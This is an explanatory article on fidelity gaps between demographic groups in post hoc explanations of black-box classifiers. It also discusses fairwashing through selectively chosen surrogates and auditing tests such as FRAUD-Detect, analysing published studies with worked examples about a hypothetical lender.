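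They used four datasets. Adult records whether 48,842 people in census data earned more than $50,000, LSAC whether 20,427 law students passed the bar exam, MIMIC whether 21,139 patients died in intensive care, and Recidivism whether 6,150 defendants reoffended. They compared the sexes on Adult and MIMIC, five racial groups on LSAC, and two racial groups on Recidivism. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as black boxes, and they withheld the protected attribute from every model.

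The study tested two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the results for the neural networks in percentage points, with the maximum gap from average first and the mean gap between groups second.

| Data | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
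| LSAC | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| MIMIC | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Gaps were mostly smaller for the logistic regressions. The largest mean gap among them was 4.5 points, for the tree on Adult. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its feature contributions then add up to the model's prediction by construction, which makes its fidelity by this measure perfect. This is not evidence that its explanations were equally good for everyone. Gaps appeared once Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to some of the features. LIME's gaps also grew as it used fewer features, while the global surrogates showed a less regular pattern.

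Balagopalan and colleagues report that many of these gaps are statistically significant, but they appear to test only whether the gaps from five repetitions exceed zero. Neither measure can be negative, so five small positive values produced by noise would pass (p = 0.031). The variation between repetitions is a better guide. The tree's mean gap on LSAC was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is hard to attribute to chance. The GAM's mean gap on Recidivism was 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, about what noise alone would produce.

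The group with the least faithful explanation was often not the smallest. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, it was the largest group in seven, the smallest in six and one of the middle-sized racial groups on LSAC in three. For LIME's large gap on Adult, the ratio of the two measures implies that this group made up about two-thirds of the data, which is consistent with it being men. Errors on small groups affect the average score least, but an auditor who checks only minorities can still miss the group with the least faithful explanation.

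A small gap in agreement can also hide a failure on rare outputs. On MIMIC, the logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would agree with it 96% of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also used AUROC, which here is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher risk of death to a random patient the model predicts will die than to a random patient the model predicts will survive. The tree's mean gap between the sexes was 1.2 points in agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC.

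### Causes and remedies

Unequal numbers in the black box's training data do not explain the gaps. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the networks on equal numbers from each group, the tree's mean gap on LSAC rose from 7.4 to 9.1 points.

They next trained networks to have smaller parity gaps. The tree's mean gap then fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points on MIMIC and from 7.4 to 0.8 on LSAC. The original LSAC network had learned from equal numbers of passes and failures, but the new one had not. An ordinary network trained without that balancing had a gap of 3.9 points, so only the fall from 3.9 to 0.8 can reasonably be credited to the fairness training.

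Another possible cause is that permitted features reveal group membership. Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten MIMIC features that carried no measurable information about sex, and the global surrogates' gaps in agreement fell to 0.6 points or less. But the models trained on those features predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes high agreement easy for both sexes. On LSAC, the same procedure produced models that gave every student the same prediction. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the models' nearly uniform predictions could also account for the smaller gaps.

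The remedies only partly worked. For LIME, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted each local model twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases the first fit got wrong. This reduced the AUROC gaps for the neural networks on three datasets but not on Recidivism, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained even on some of the improved datasets. For the tree, they repeated cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reliably reduce the gaps, and it made them considerably larger for the logistic regression on MIMIC.

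Such rebalancing can backfire when the tree must stay small, as with the lender's model. Suppose the auditor counts each young part-time worker 19 times, giving them the same total weight as the other 950 applicants, and allows one split, on either income or age. The income rule now gets 570 weighted cases wrong. Refusing everyone under 25 and approving everyone else gets 370 wrong, so the auditor's algorithm should choose this age rule. It is right about all 50 young part-time workers but wrong about 370 other applicants, and overall fidelity drops from 97% to 63%. The errors now fall on other applicants, and removing them requires a larger tree.

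To estimate the practical harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a model's prediction and its explanation to decide whether a student will pass the bar. If the prediction is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. If the prediction is wrong, the officer decides correctly 65% of the time with a good explanation and 68% with a poor one, because a poor explanation may alert the officer to the error. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions about them. With 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get the wrong decision because of unequal explanations.

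That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The figures for good explanations come from a study of people judging beer reviews, and those for poor ones are largely assumptions. With these figures, a poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.2 points when the model is right 90% of the time, so the simulation could find only modest harm. The simulation also represents explanations as advice on single decisions. A misleading global summary could do more damage, since one reader's approval of a model affects everyone the model is later used to assess.

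### Other measurements of explanation quality

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, examined more aspects of quality, but only for local explanations. They applied six explanation methods to a logistic regression and a neural network on each of three datasets: German credit records, student performance and COMPAS. They compared men with women on the first two and racial groups on the third.

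| Aspect | How Dai and colleagues measured it | Significant group differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, against known weights | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and the model's | 2 of 18 tests |
| Fidelity, by prediction gap | Change in the prediction after adding noise to all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with more than negligible importance | 11 of 36 |
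| Stability | Change in the explanation after adding noise to the input | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | Change when the method runs again on the same input | 1 of 36 |

Differences appeared in 30 of 162 tests (18.5%), compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% threshold. Each test compared averages from five random splits of the same data, so the results are not independent, and the excess over eight is only rough evidence. Seven of the 11 differences in prediction gap involved the neural network, which Dai and colleagues expected because most of these methods rely on locally linear approximations. They also note that a difference in sparsity need not be a fault, since a model may actually use more features for one group.

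In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues used Balagopalan and colleagues' two measures to separate possible causes of fidelity gaps between groups. They simulated 20,000 cases, trained black boxes on them and explained the predictions with LIME. When the black box did not use group membership, raising the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the mean gap at about 0.2 points. Removing part of the disadvantaged group's range from the training data had a larger effect, producing a gap of up to about 4.5 points for a neural network.

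The largest gaps arose when the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. When Mhasawade and colleagues increased this difference from moderate to high, one neural network's gap rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points. At least for LIME, having few examples of a group seems to matter less than whether the group follows a different pattern. A global surrogate may be more sensitive to group size, because it has to describe every group with the same few rules, whereas LIME fits a new formula for each person.

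Groups can also receive different explanations when their data are otherwise identical. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six local explanation methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". All six methods showed significant gender differences in faithfulness, robustness and complexity in some settings. The differences persisted when the models were trained only on data balanced with such pairs, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the explanation methods.

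*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations that language models wrote about other models' predictions, and found a mechanism closer to the lender's case. Certain feature values triggered faithfulness errors regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups than in others. Similarly, the income rule treats all high earners alike, but its errors fall on young part-time workers because only they have the combination of features it ignores.

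Explanations can also serve groups unequally in ways other than unequal fidelity. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that even when explanations treat groups equally, the groups may not be able to understand and act on them equally well.

Fidelity is also hardest to measure on small groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) notes that the variance of a group's average score is inversely proportional to the group's size. If the lender's 50 young part-time workers are a sample from a larger population, their fidelity of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. With only five workers, the estimate would be nearly useless. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combinations of protected attributes for this reason, but the lender's group also combines two attributes,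 age and part-time work.

### Why training drops rare behaviour first

An algorithm that maximises average agreement values a rule only by the share of cases it corrects, and for some algorithms this gives an exact cut-off. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) studies rule lists that minimise

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. It proves that every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the data. Deleting a rule saves λ and adds at most the share of cases that the rule had right. If that share were below λ, the shorter list would score better, so the original list could not have been optimal.

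In a rule list for the lender, the exception takes one extra rule, "refuse if under 25 and part-time", placed before the income rule. It corrects 3% of cases, so the optimal list leaves it out whenever λ is above 3%. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves a similar result for trees, where λ is the penalty for each leaf. The exception needs two extra leaves, so an optimal tree leaves it out once λ exceeds 1.5%. One of the paper's examples uses a λ of 0.5% for records of 7,215 defendants, so each leaf must classify at least 37 people correctly. If the labels came from a black box, an optimal tree with that penalty could not give a separate leaf to a rule that affected only 36 people.

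The models in these papers predict real outcomes, but the proofs hold for labels from any source, including another model's predictions. The proofs also concern the best possible list or tree, so a more thorough search would not restore the omitted exception. The complexity penalty does not account for harm, so thirty wrong approvals count the same whether they are scattered at random or hide the model's refusal of everyone in one group.

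More data does not change this either. Bastani and colleagues report that sampling new inputs for branches with little data greatly reduces overfitting in larger trees. But the lender's exception still affects only 3% of applicants.

A related effect occurs when researchers train a small "student" network on the predictions of a large "teacher" to make the student more accurate. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that this raised average performance on image classification but could reduce it for classes with few examples. They traced the harm to the student copying and amplifying the teacher's errors. A surrogate should copy the errors of the model it explains, but amplifying them would lower its fidelity.

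### Inputs that the data lack

Testing on held-out data protects against a surrogate that has only memorised its training cases. But held-out applicants come from the same population, so young part-time workers are about 5% of them too, and the income rule still scores about 97%. If the lender opened a branch in a university town where these workers made up 40% of applicants, the rule's fidelity there would be 76%, even if the model, the rule and the approval rates within each group stayed the same.

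Rare behaviour may not show up in the test sample at all. If a surrogate matches the model on all 1,000 held-out cases, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of the population sampled. A larger sample lowers this limit, but no sample from the population can show what the model does with inputs that never occur in it. For example, a surrogate that matches a lender's model on every applicant so far could still differ from it on every applicant from a country where the lender has yet to do business.

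*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* measured how much fidelity surrogates lose when the population changes. It used MUSE and other methods to fit surrogates to a neural network's outputs for people in one place, then tested them on people from another. The records came from bail cases in two states, high schools in two districts and hospitals in two counties.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
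|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| One decision set, trained for robustness | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Several decision sets, trained for robustness | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost between 21% and 23% of its fidelity. Some of this loss may be ordinary overfitting, because the starting fidelity was measured on the data used to fit the surrogate, not on held-out people from the same place. The robust versions, fitted to do well under the worst of many small changes to the inputs, lost at most about 7%. With a single decision set, making the surrogate robust lowered its fidelity in the original population, and on the bail data the robust set was only slightly better than MUSE in the new state.

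Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues also used held-out data, so they could separate the two effects. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), they trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the models' internal representations. These simplified versions are not surrogates trained on outputs, but researchers also use them to understand a complex model through a simpler one. On new sentences with bracket patterns seen in training, a version with its representations reduced to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version was often wrong.

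A different simplification matched the original model everywhere except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied this version would overestimate how well the original copes with new inputs, whereas the first version would lead them to underestimate it. Readers therefore cannot correct for the problem by assuming that summaries always err in the same direction on unfamiliar cases.

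An auditor who can query the black box can choose which inputs to test instead of relying on the population's mix. The lender's auditor could submit 1,000 applications from young part-time workers with varied incomes and compare the outputs. This would expose the missing exception and might also help detect deliberate manipulation. But the auditor would first have to suspect that age and part-time work together matter, and the income rule includes neither.

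## How equally faithful summaries can make an unfair model look fair

Two summaries with the same fidelity can be wrong about different people. The lender's income rule wrongly approves 30 young part-time workers. Suppose that 30 other applicants, all aged 25 or over, earn between 39,000 and 40,000, and the model refuses them because their incomes are too low. A second summary, "approve if income is at least 39,000, unless the applicant is under 25 and works part-time", wrongly approves these 30 and matches the model on everyone else.

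| | Fidelity | Approved, under 25 | Approved, 25 and over | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | – | 35% | 62.5% | 27.5 points |
| Income rule | 97% | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Second summary | 97% | 35% | 66.3% | 31.3 points |

A lender that wanted to appear fair to young applicants would show an auditor the income rule. It could even defend this choice by pointing out that the income rule is the shorter of two equally faithful summaries.

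Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study this kind of selection in explanations of single decisions. In their fictional example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have been approved with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that identifying as male would also have been enough. They point out that a provider can look through the available explanations, pick one, and only then announce a criterion that ranks it first. They note that providers could choose among global surrogates in a similar way, because many surrogates may have comparable fidelity but differ in fairness.

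### Fairwashing and the audit

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company fears an audit of a model that treats two groups unequally. Some of the people affected, called the suing group, have complained. The company runs its model on their records, fits many readable surrogates to the outputs, and hands over one that looks fairer than the model. The auditor, who may be a regulator or the users themselves, sees neither the model nor the rejected surrogates.

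The company can truthfully report the fidelity score of the summary it chose, and a high score will make the model seem as fair as the summary. Aïvodji and colleagues see a legal loophole here, because the European Union's data protection law covers explanations of automated decisions but does not specify what makes an explanation valid.

This deception differs from the one in the bail experiment. Lakkaraju and Bastani's summaries left out race and gender but reproduced the model's output for about 98% of defendants, so they would have kept most of any gap in outcomes. A fairwashed summary shrinks the gap by giving some people a different output from the model's. How much it can shrink the gap is therefore limited by the size of the groups and how often the summary disagrees with the model.

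### The first results

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, predicting which of 32,561 people in the Adult Income census data earned more than $50,000 and which of 6,167 offenders in ProPublica's Florida data would reoffend. They trained a random forest on one part of each dataset and used another part as the suing group. They then produced short rule lists that imitated the forest, selecting them for both fidelity and apparent fairness.

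| | Forest's parity gap | Summary's parity gap | Summary's fidelity | Forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | 84.3% |
| Recidivism, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | 65.9% |

All these figures are for the suing group. On both datasets, the summary shows less than half of the forest's gap.

The Adult result is the more worrying of the two. A summary with 91% fidelity looks respectable, but an auditor who calculated approval rates from the summary would find a gap of about 6 points instead of 13. That fidelity is also less impressive than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less. A summary that predicted a low income for everyone would probably agree with the forest around 80% of the time and have no parity gap.

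The recidivism summary describes the forest poorly and should not convince anyone. Its predictions differ from the forest's for one person in four. Hiding 9 points of a parity gap requires changing at most 4.5% of outputs, even when the groups are equal in size, so most of the summary's errors are unrelated to hiding the gap. Later experiments by the same researchers on similar data produced ordinary rule lists with about 90% fidelity, so an auditor who knew what was achievable would ask why this one reached only 75%.

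An auditor without that knowledge might let it pass, because researchers have published honest surrogates with fidelities in the same range, including MUSE's 72% to 75% on short texts. Also, no law that Aïvodji and colleagues discuss sets a minimum fidelity.

FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's outputs, ranked being male second for the random forest trained on Adult Income and last for the chosen summary of that forest. On the recidivism data, the race feature fell from fifth place for the forest to thirteenth for the summary. An auditor who believed the summary was a faithful copy and ran such a tool on it would conclude that gender and race hardly affect the forest's outputs.

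The same approach worked on individual complaints. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women in the suing group of the Adult dataset whom the forest had rejected and whose closest neighbours in the data showed a parity gap above 5 points. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same decision as the forest and had no parity gap among her neighbours. This is easier than summarising the whole model, because the rule list has to match the forest on only one person.

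### A larger test

The 2019 experiments also covered three other kinds of black box, but only on Adult Income, which left open whether fairwashing works more generally. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the experiment with four datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS, records of credit-card default, and responses to a bank's marketing campaign. The black boxes they trained on each dataset were a neural network, a random forest and two kinds of model that add up the outputs of many small trees. The surrogates were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions.

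The study used four measures of unfairness. The first was the parity gap. The second compared how often each group received a wrong prediction, whether favourable or unfavourable. The third compared how often the model correctly identified people in the positive class, and the fourth combined the second and third.

Across all four black boxes and all four measures, logistic-regression summaries that were at least 50% less unfair than the black box kept a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit default. The table gives results for the parity gap only, with the range across the black boxes. An ordinary summary is a logistic regression fitted without regard to fairness.

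| Dataset | Black boxes' parity gap | Fidelity of ordinary summary | Fidelity with the gap at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 16 to 17 points | 94% to 95% | 92% to 94% |
| Marketing | 9 to 10 points | 97% to 98% | 96% to 97% |
| COMPAS | 24 to 28 points | 93% to 94% | 81% to 84% |
| Credit default | 2 to 3 points | 88% to 92% | 91% to 94% |

Halving the apparent gap reduced fidelity by about 2 percentage points or less on Adult Income and the marketing data, and by 10 to 12 points on COMPAS. The drop was larger on COMPAS partly because its models had larger gaps, so a summary had to misstate more decisions to halve the apparent gap.

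The credit results are weak evidence. The models' gaps were only 2 to 3 points, so halving them removes a point or so. The fairer-looking summaries were also more faithful than the ordinary ones. Since they only had to meet an extra condition, the ordinary search could have chosen them too, so it must have missed better formulas.

The results for the other three measures, where unfairness halved with almost no loss of fidelity, look even more alarming but are probably an artefact. For example, the random forest on COMPAS wrongly labelled people who did not reoffend as future offenders at rates that differed by 28 points between the racial groups. Some decision trees agreed with this forest on 97% of defendants and supposedly had a gap of only 3 points. But the people who did not reoffend in each racial group make up roughly a quarter of the data, so closing 25 points of the gap would require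 different outputs for at least 6% of all defendants. The trees differed from the forest on only 3%.

This is probably because the researchers compared the forest's outputs with what defendants later did, but compared the trees' outputs with the forest's. A perfect copy of an unfair model would have no errors in the second comparison, and so no gap in error rates between groups. The parity gap avoids this problem because it depends only on a model's outputs and group membership. The evidence that fairwashing requires little loss of fidelity therefore comes mainly from the parity results for Adult Income and the marketing data.

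### New people and other models

A company could tailor a summary so closely to the people who complained that it failed on anyone else. In preliminary tests in 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity on people outside the suing group and suggested that the explanation might fail if more people joined the complaint.

In their 2021 experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues measured fidelity and unfairness again on a held-out test set and found that fairwashed summaries generalise beyond the suing group. A company could therefore prepare one summary in response to current complaints and reuse it to justify the model's later decisions.

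The summaries also transferred to other black boxes. Aïvodji and colleagues compared summaries made for one model with the outputs of the other three. On Adult Income, logistic regressions limited to a 5-point parity gap agreed with the model they were made for on 91% to 92% of cases, and with the other models on 90% to 92%. Summaries also transferred on the other datasets, though not for every pair of models at every limit.

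The similarity of the black boxes helps explain this result. On Adult Income, any two of them gave the same output for 95% to 96% of people. If a summary matches one model on 92% of cases and a second model matches the first on 95%, the summary must match the second on at least 87%. The summary's own parity gap for a given group of people is the same whichever model the company claims it describes. A company could replace its model with a similar one and keep showing the old summary.

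A drop in fidelity is therefore a weak warning sign of manipulation. Testing the summary on new people may not reveal a drop. Comparing its score with the usual scores for such data does not help much either, because the kind of surrogate can affect fidelity more than manipulation does. On Adult Income, ordinary rule lists had a fidelity of 86% to 88%, lower than the 92% to 94% of logistic regressions that hid half the gap. An auditor who judged by fidelity alone would trust those manipulated regressions more than the ordinary rule lists.

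On COMPAS, the sign has some value because fidelity falls a lot, from about 94% to 82%. But an auditor would notice the fall only by knowing that 94% was possible. To find that out, the auditor would have to fit another surrogate of the same kind to the model's outputs, and the auditor in the 2019 scenario does not have those outputs. Later work, including *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), examines whether auditors with more access can detect fairwashing.

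### The Rashomon set as a measure of risk

The two summaries of the lender's model belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines the set as all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. For surrogates, error means disagreement with the black box, so the set contains every summary of a given kind whose fidelity is close to the highest possible.

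Listing every member of such a set is usually infeasible, but an analyst can search for its extremes. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a method for predictive models. It fixes the largest acceptable error, then finds the models with the smallest and largest disparity between groups among those that meet the limit:

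lowest gap = minimum of gap(f) over all f with error(f) ≤ ε

highest gap = maximum of gap(f) over all f with error(f) ≤ ε

They applied it to COMPAS. The candidates were logistic regressions that used a defendant's age and number of previous offences, and whose error on the training data was at most 1% higher than COMPAS's. Among these models, the average predicted risk for black defendants ranged from 6 percentage points below that for white defendants to 12 points above. COMPAS itself had a larger difference than any of them, at 19.4 points.

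Coston and colleagues want to help courts and lenders find and adopt a fairer model. If a court replaced COMPAS with one of these alternatives, defendants would receive different scores. When a company uses the same freedom to choose a fairer-looking surrogate, it still uses the old model to make decisions, so nobody is treated differently.

In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues used this method to measure the risk of fairwashing. They replaced the true outcomes with the black box's outputs and computed the lowest and highest parity gaps among logistic regressions that imitated the black box about equally well. A company has little to gain by choosing its summary carefully if the range is narrow and close to the black box's own gap. When the range is wide, the gap in any one summary is poor evidence about the black box.

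For the lender, summaries that disagree with the model on at most 30 applicants could have a parity gap between under-25s and older applicants of 12.5 to 42.5 points. The income rule has the smallest gap in this range. A readable summary may not be able to reach the largest, because it would have to refuse 30 particular young applicants whom the model approves, and there may be no short rule that picks them out. The range therefore depends on which kind of surrogate the analyst considers, and a range calculated for logistic regressions does not apply to a company that uses trees as surrogates.

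Aïvodji and colleagues report a wider measured range on Adult Income than on COMPAS but don't explain the difference. Looser fidelity requirements cannot be the reason, because the Adult summaries in this analysis had fidelities of about 90% to 96%, while those for COMPAS went as low as 65%, which in principle left much more room to move the gap.

One possible explanation is that the features reveal gender in the Adult data more reliably than they reveal race in the COMPAS data, at least if the summaries could not use gender or race directly. The Adult data describe family relationships with labels such as "husband" and "wife", which almost give away a person's gender. Changing the weights on these labels can raise or lower a formula's predictions for women while leaving most men's unchanged. In the COMPAS data, age and previous offences are correlated with race but do not identify it. Changing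 their weights alters predictions for many people in both groups, so the formula loses fidelity faster than it closes the gap. The explanation would also fit the greater loss of fidelity from halving the gap on COMPAS, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Lowering the fidelity requirement enlarges the set very quickly. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study the largest possible Rashomon set, which counts every different pattern of outputs as a separate model. Counting this way, there are about 10²³ models that disagree with the lender's on exactly 10 of its 1,000 applicants, and about 10⁵⁷ that disagree on exactly 30. Hardly any of these patterns correspond to a short rule list, but the growth explains why a 90% threshold leaves far more summaries to choose from than a 99% threshold.

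Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues also found that a model chosen at random from the set is much less fair than the fairest one in it. They studied predictive models, but if the same holds for surrogates, an unusually flattering summary is more likely to come from someone who was looking for one. This is only a weak reason for suspicion, because analysts do not choose summaries at random. In the lender's case, a preference for short summaries was enough to select the income rule, which is as flattering as any summary with 97% fidelity can be.

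Popoola and Sheppard therefore regard fairwashing as a structural risk of all explanations produced after the fact, and they criticise an earlier survey for treating it as just one kind of attack. The income rule partly supports them, because it would mislead a reader in the same way whether the lender chose it in good or bad faith. The motive still affects which errors a regulator should expect. An honest analyst will sometimes make a model look less fair than it is, as the second summary does, whereas a company that chooses summaries for appearance will always make its model look fairer than it is.

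The range has a practical drawback for auditing, because computing it requires the black box's outputs, and anyone who has those outputs and knows each person's group can calculate the model's real parity gap. It is more useful for deciding in advance whether a given kind of summary, on a given kind of data, can count as evidence of fairness.

### What the experiments leave open

The datasets are old and small by the standards of a modern lender. The Adult records date from 1994 and the Florida ones from 2013 and 2014, and each describes a person with about a dozen attributes. A model with hundreds of features might be easier to fairwash, because there would be more ways to summarize it, or harder, because perhaps no short summary would reach an acceptable fidelity.

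All the black-box models made yes-or-no predictions, and the fairness measures compared two groups at a time. Many lenders also set interest rates or credit limits, and a summary of those decisions would have to match numbers. A company facing a careful auditor might need a summary that looks fair by gender, race and age at once. Each additional requirement rules out some candidate summaries, so results for a single attribute may overstate how easily a company could find one that makes an unfair model look fair.

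The harm also depends on whether the hidden gap had a legitimate explanation. The Adult models predicted high incomes less often for women partly because fewer women in the 1994 data earned high incomes.

Neither fairwashing study showed its summaries to people. The bail experiment suggests that readers look for the names of prohibited features, and few would work out approval rates from a rule list. A fairwashed summary that mentioned race might therefore fail to reassure an ordinary reader, even if its parity gap was small. It would be more persuasive to auditors who calculate those rates, a smaller group whose judgments have greater consequences.

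None of these studies documents a real company that has fairwashed a model with a surrogate. The 2019 scenario is hypothetical, the 2021 work measures what is possible, and the lender in Hinns and colleagues' example is fictional. Computing time would not be much of an obstacle, since each of the 2021 summaries took an average of five minutes to produce on a single processor. The absence of known cases is weak evidence about how often fairwashing happens, because an outsider who receives one summary has no record of the others the company considered, and without access to the model cannot tell whether a misleading summary was chosen to flatter the model or misleads by accident.

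## Detecting a manipulated summary

An auditor without access to the model may still be able to check a summary, because people who complain about a model usually know what it decided about them. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed a test in which the auditor runs the company's surrogate on the complainants' records and compares its outputs with those decisions. Some differences are inevitable because honest surrogates also make errors. Even when these errors are spread evenly, they make an unfair model look fairer than it is.

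### Why an honest summary understates a gap

Suppose a surrogate reproduces a share T of the model's approvals and wrongly approves a share F of the people whom the model refuses, and that T and F are the same in two groups. If the model approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves

pT + (1 − p)F = F + (T − F)p

Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's removes the F that stands alone, so

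surrogate's parity gap = (T − F) × model's parity gap

Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If, in both groups, the surrogate approves 90% of the people the model approves (T = 0.9) and 5% of those it refuses (F = 0.05), it approves 56% and 39% overall, so a 20-point gap appears as 17 points. The gap narrows because the surrogate wrongly refuses a larger share of the first group and wrongly approves a larger share of the second.

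Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing if the model has a parity gap. Here they count any amount by which the surrogate's gap falls short of the model's as fairwashing, whether or not anyone intended it. By the formula, this shortfall is the model's gap multiplied by 1 + F − T, which is zero at perfect fidelity (T = 1 and F = 0). They set that case aside as trivial, so their conclusion applies only to imperfect surrogates.

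It also fails for some imperfect surrogates, because T and F can differ between groups. For example, the lender's second summary overstated the gap between younger and older applicants.

The formula also shows why overall fidelity is a poor guide when approvals are rare. Suppose a model approves 15% of one group and 5% of another group of the same size. A surrogate that misses half the approvals in each group and makes no other errors has a fidelity of 95%, but it shows an approval gap of 5 percentage points instead of 10. An auditor who checked T and F separately would notice the problem.

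### The FRAUD-Detect test

Shamsabadi and colleagues call their test FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs the complainants' records, the model's decision about each complainant, each complainant's group, and the ability to run the surrogate. The company has to provide a surrogate but doesn't have to give the auditor access to the model.

For each group, the auditor draws up a confusion matrix, a table of four rates: T, F, the share of approvals that the surrogate misses (1 − T), and the share of refusals that it gets right (1 − F). An honest surrogate should have similar rates in both groups. To hide a gap, a surrogate has to approve more people in one group or fewer in the other, which usually pushes the rates apart. FRAUD-Detect measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of proportions. If the four rates are a₁ to a₄ in one group and b₁ to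 b₄ in the other,

divergence = a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂) + a₃ log(a₃/b₃) + a₄ log(a₄/b₄)

The divergence is zero when the groups have identical rates. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The lender's income rule makes no errors on applicants aged 25 and over. Among younger applicants, it reproduces all 70 approvals but wrongly approves 30 of the 130 people the model refuses, so F is 23%. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.26 with the older group first but infinite with the younger group first, because the formula then divides by the older group's F, which is zero. An auditor should therefore choose the order in advance and decide how to handle zeros.

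The test may flag the income rule even if the lender chose it only because it was short. It may also flag the second summary, which makes the lender look less fair and has a divergence of 0.11 or infinity, depending on the order of comparison. A high divergence shows that the errors fall unevenly, but not whom they favour or whether anyone planned them.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and bank marketing data, with decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates. The divergence generally rose as they made the surrogates look fairer. On COMPAS, when they halved the parity gap of a tree that imitated a random forest, the divergence roughly quadrupled.

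In their table, the average divergence for the same combination rises less on COMPAS, from 0.149 at what they call 5% fairwashing to 0.227 at 50%. The percentage is presumably the share of the gap that the surrogate hides. AdaBoost and XGBoost add up the outputs of many small trees.

| Black box | Tree, 5% | Tree, 50% | Logistic regression, 5% | Logistic regression, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.105 | 0.206 | 0.101 | 0.164 |
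| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Random forest | 0.149 | 0.227 | 0.145 | 0.215 |
| XGBoost | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.164 | 0.261 |

The AdaBoost model had a 21.4-point gap. At a threshold of 0.2, a manipulated high-fidelity summary could still pass while showing no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 kept the apparent gap at 10.7 points or more.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.1 is below every average in the table, even for surrogates that hide only 5% of the gap, so it would flag many summaries that are almost honest. For logistic regressions that imitate AdaBoost, the reported spread suggests that a threshold of 0.15 would flag about 5% of the almost honest summaries but miss about 43% of those that hide half the gap.

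No single threshold suits all data. On the marketing data, the averages ranged from 0.033 to 0.053 at 5% fairwashing and from 0.034 to 0.059 at 50%, so the test could barely distinguish the two. A threshold chosen for COMPAS would miss nearly all manipulation on the marketing data.

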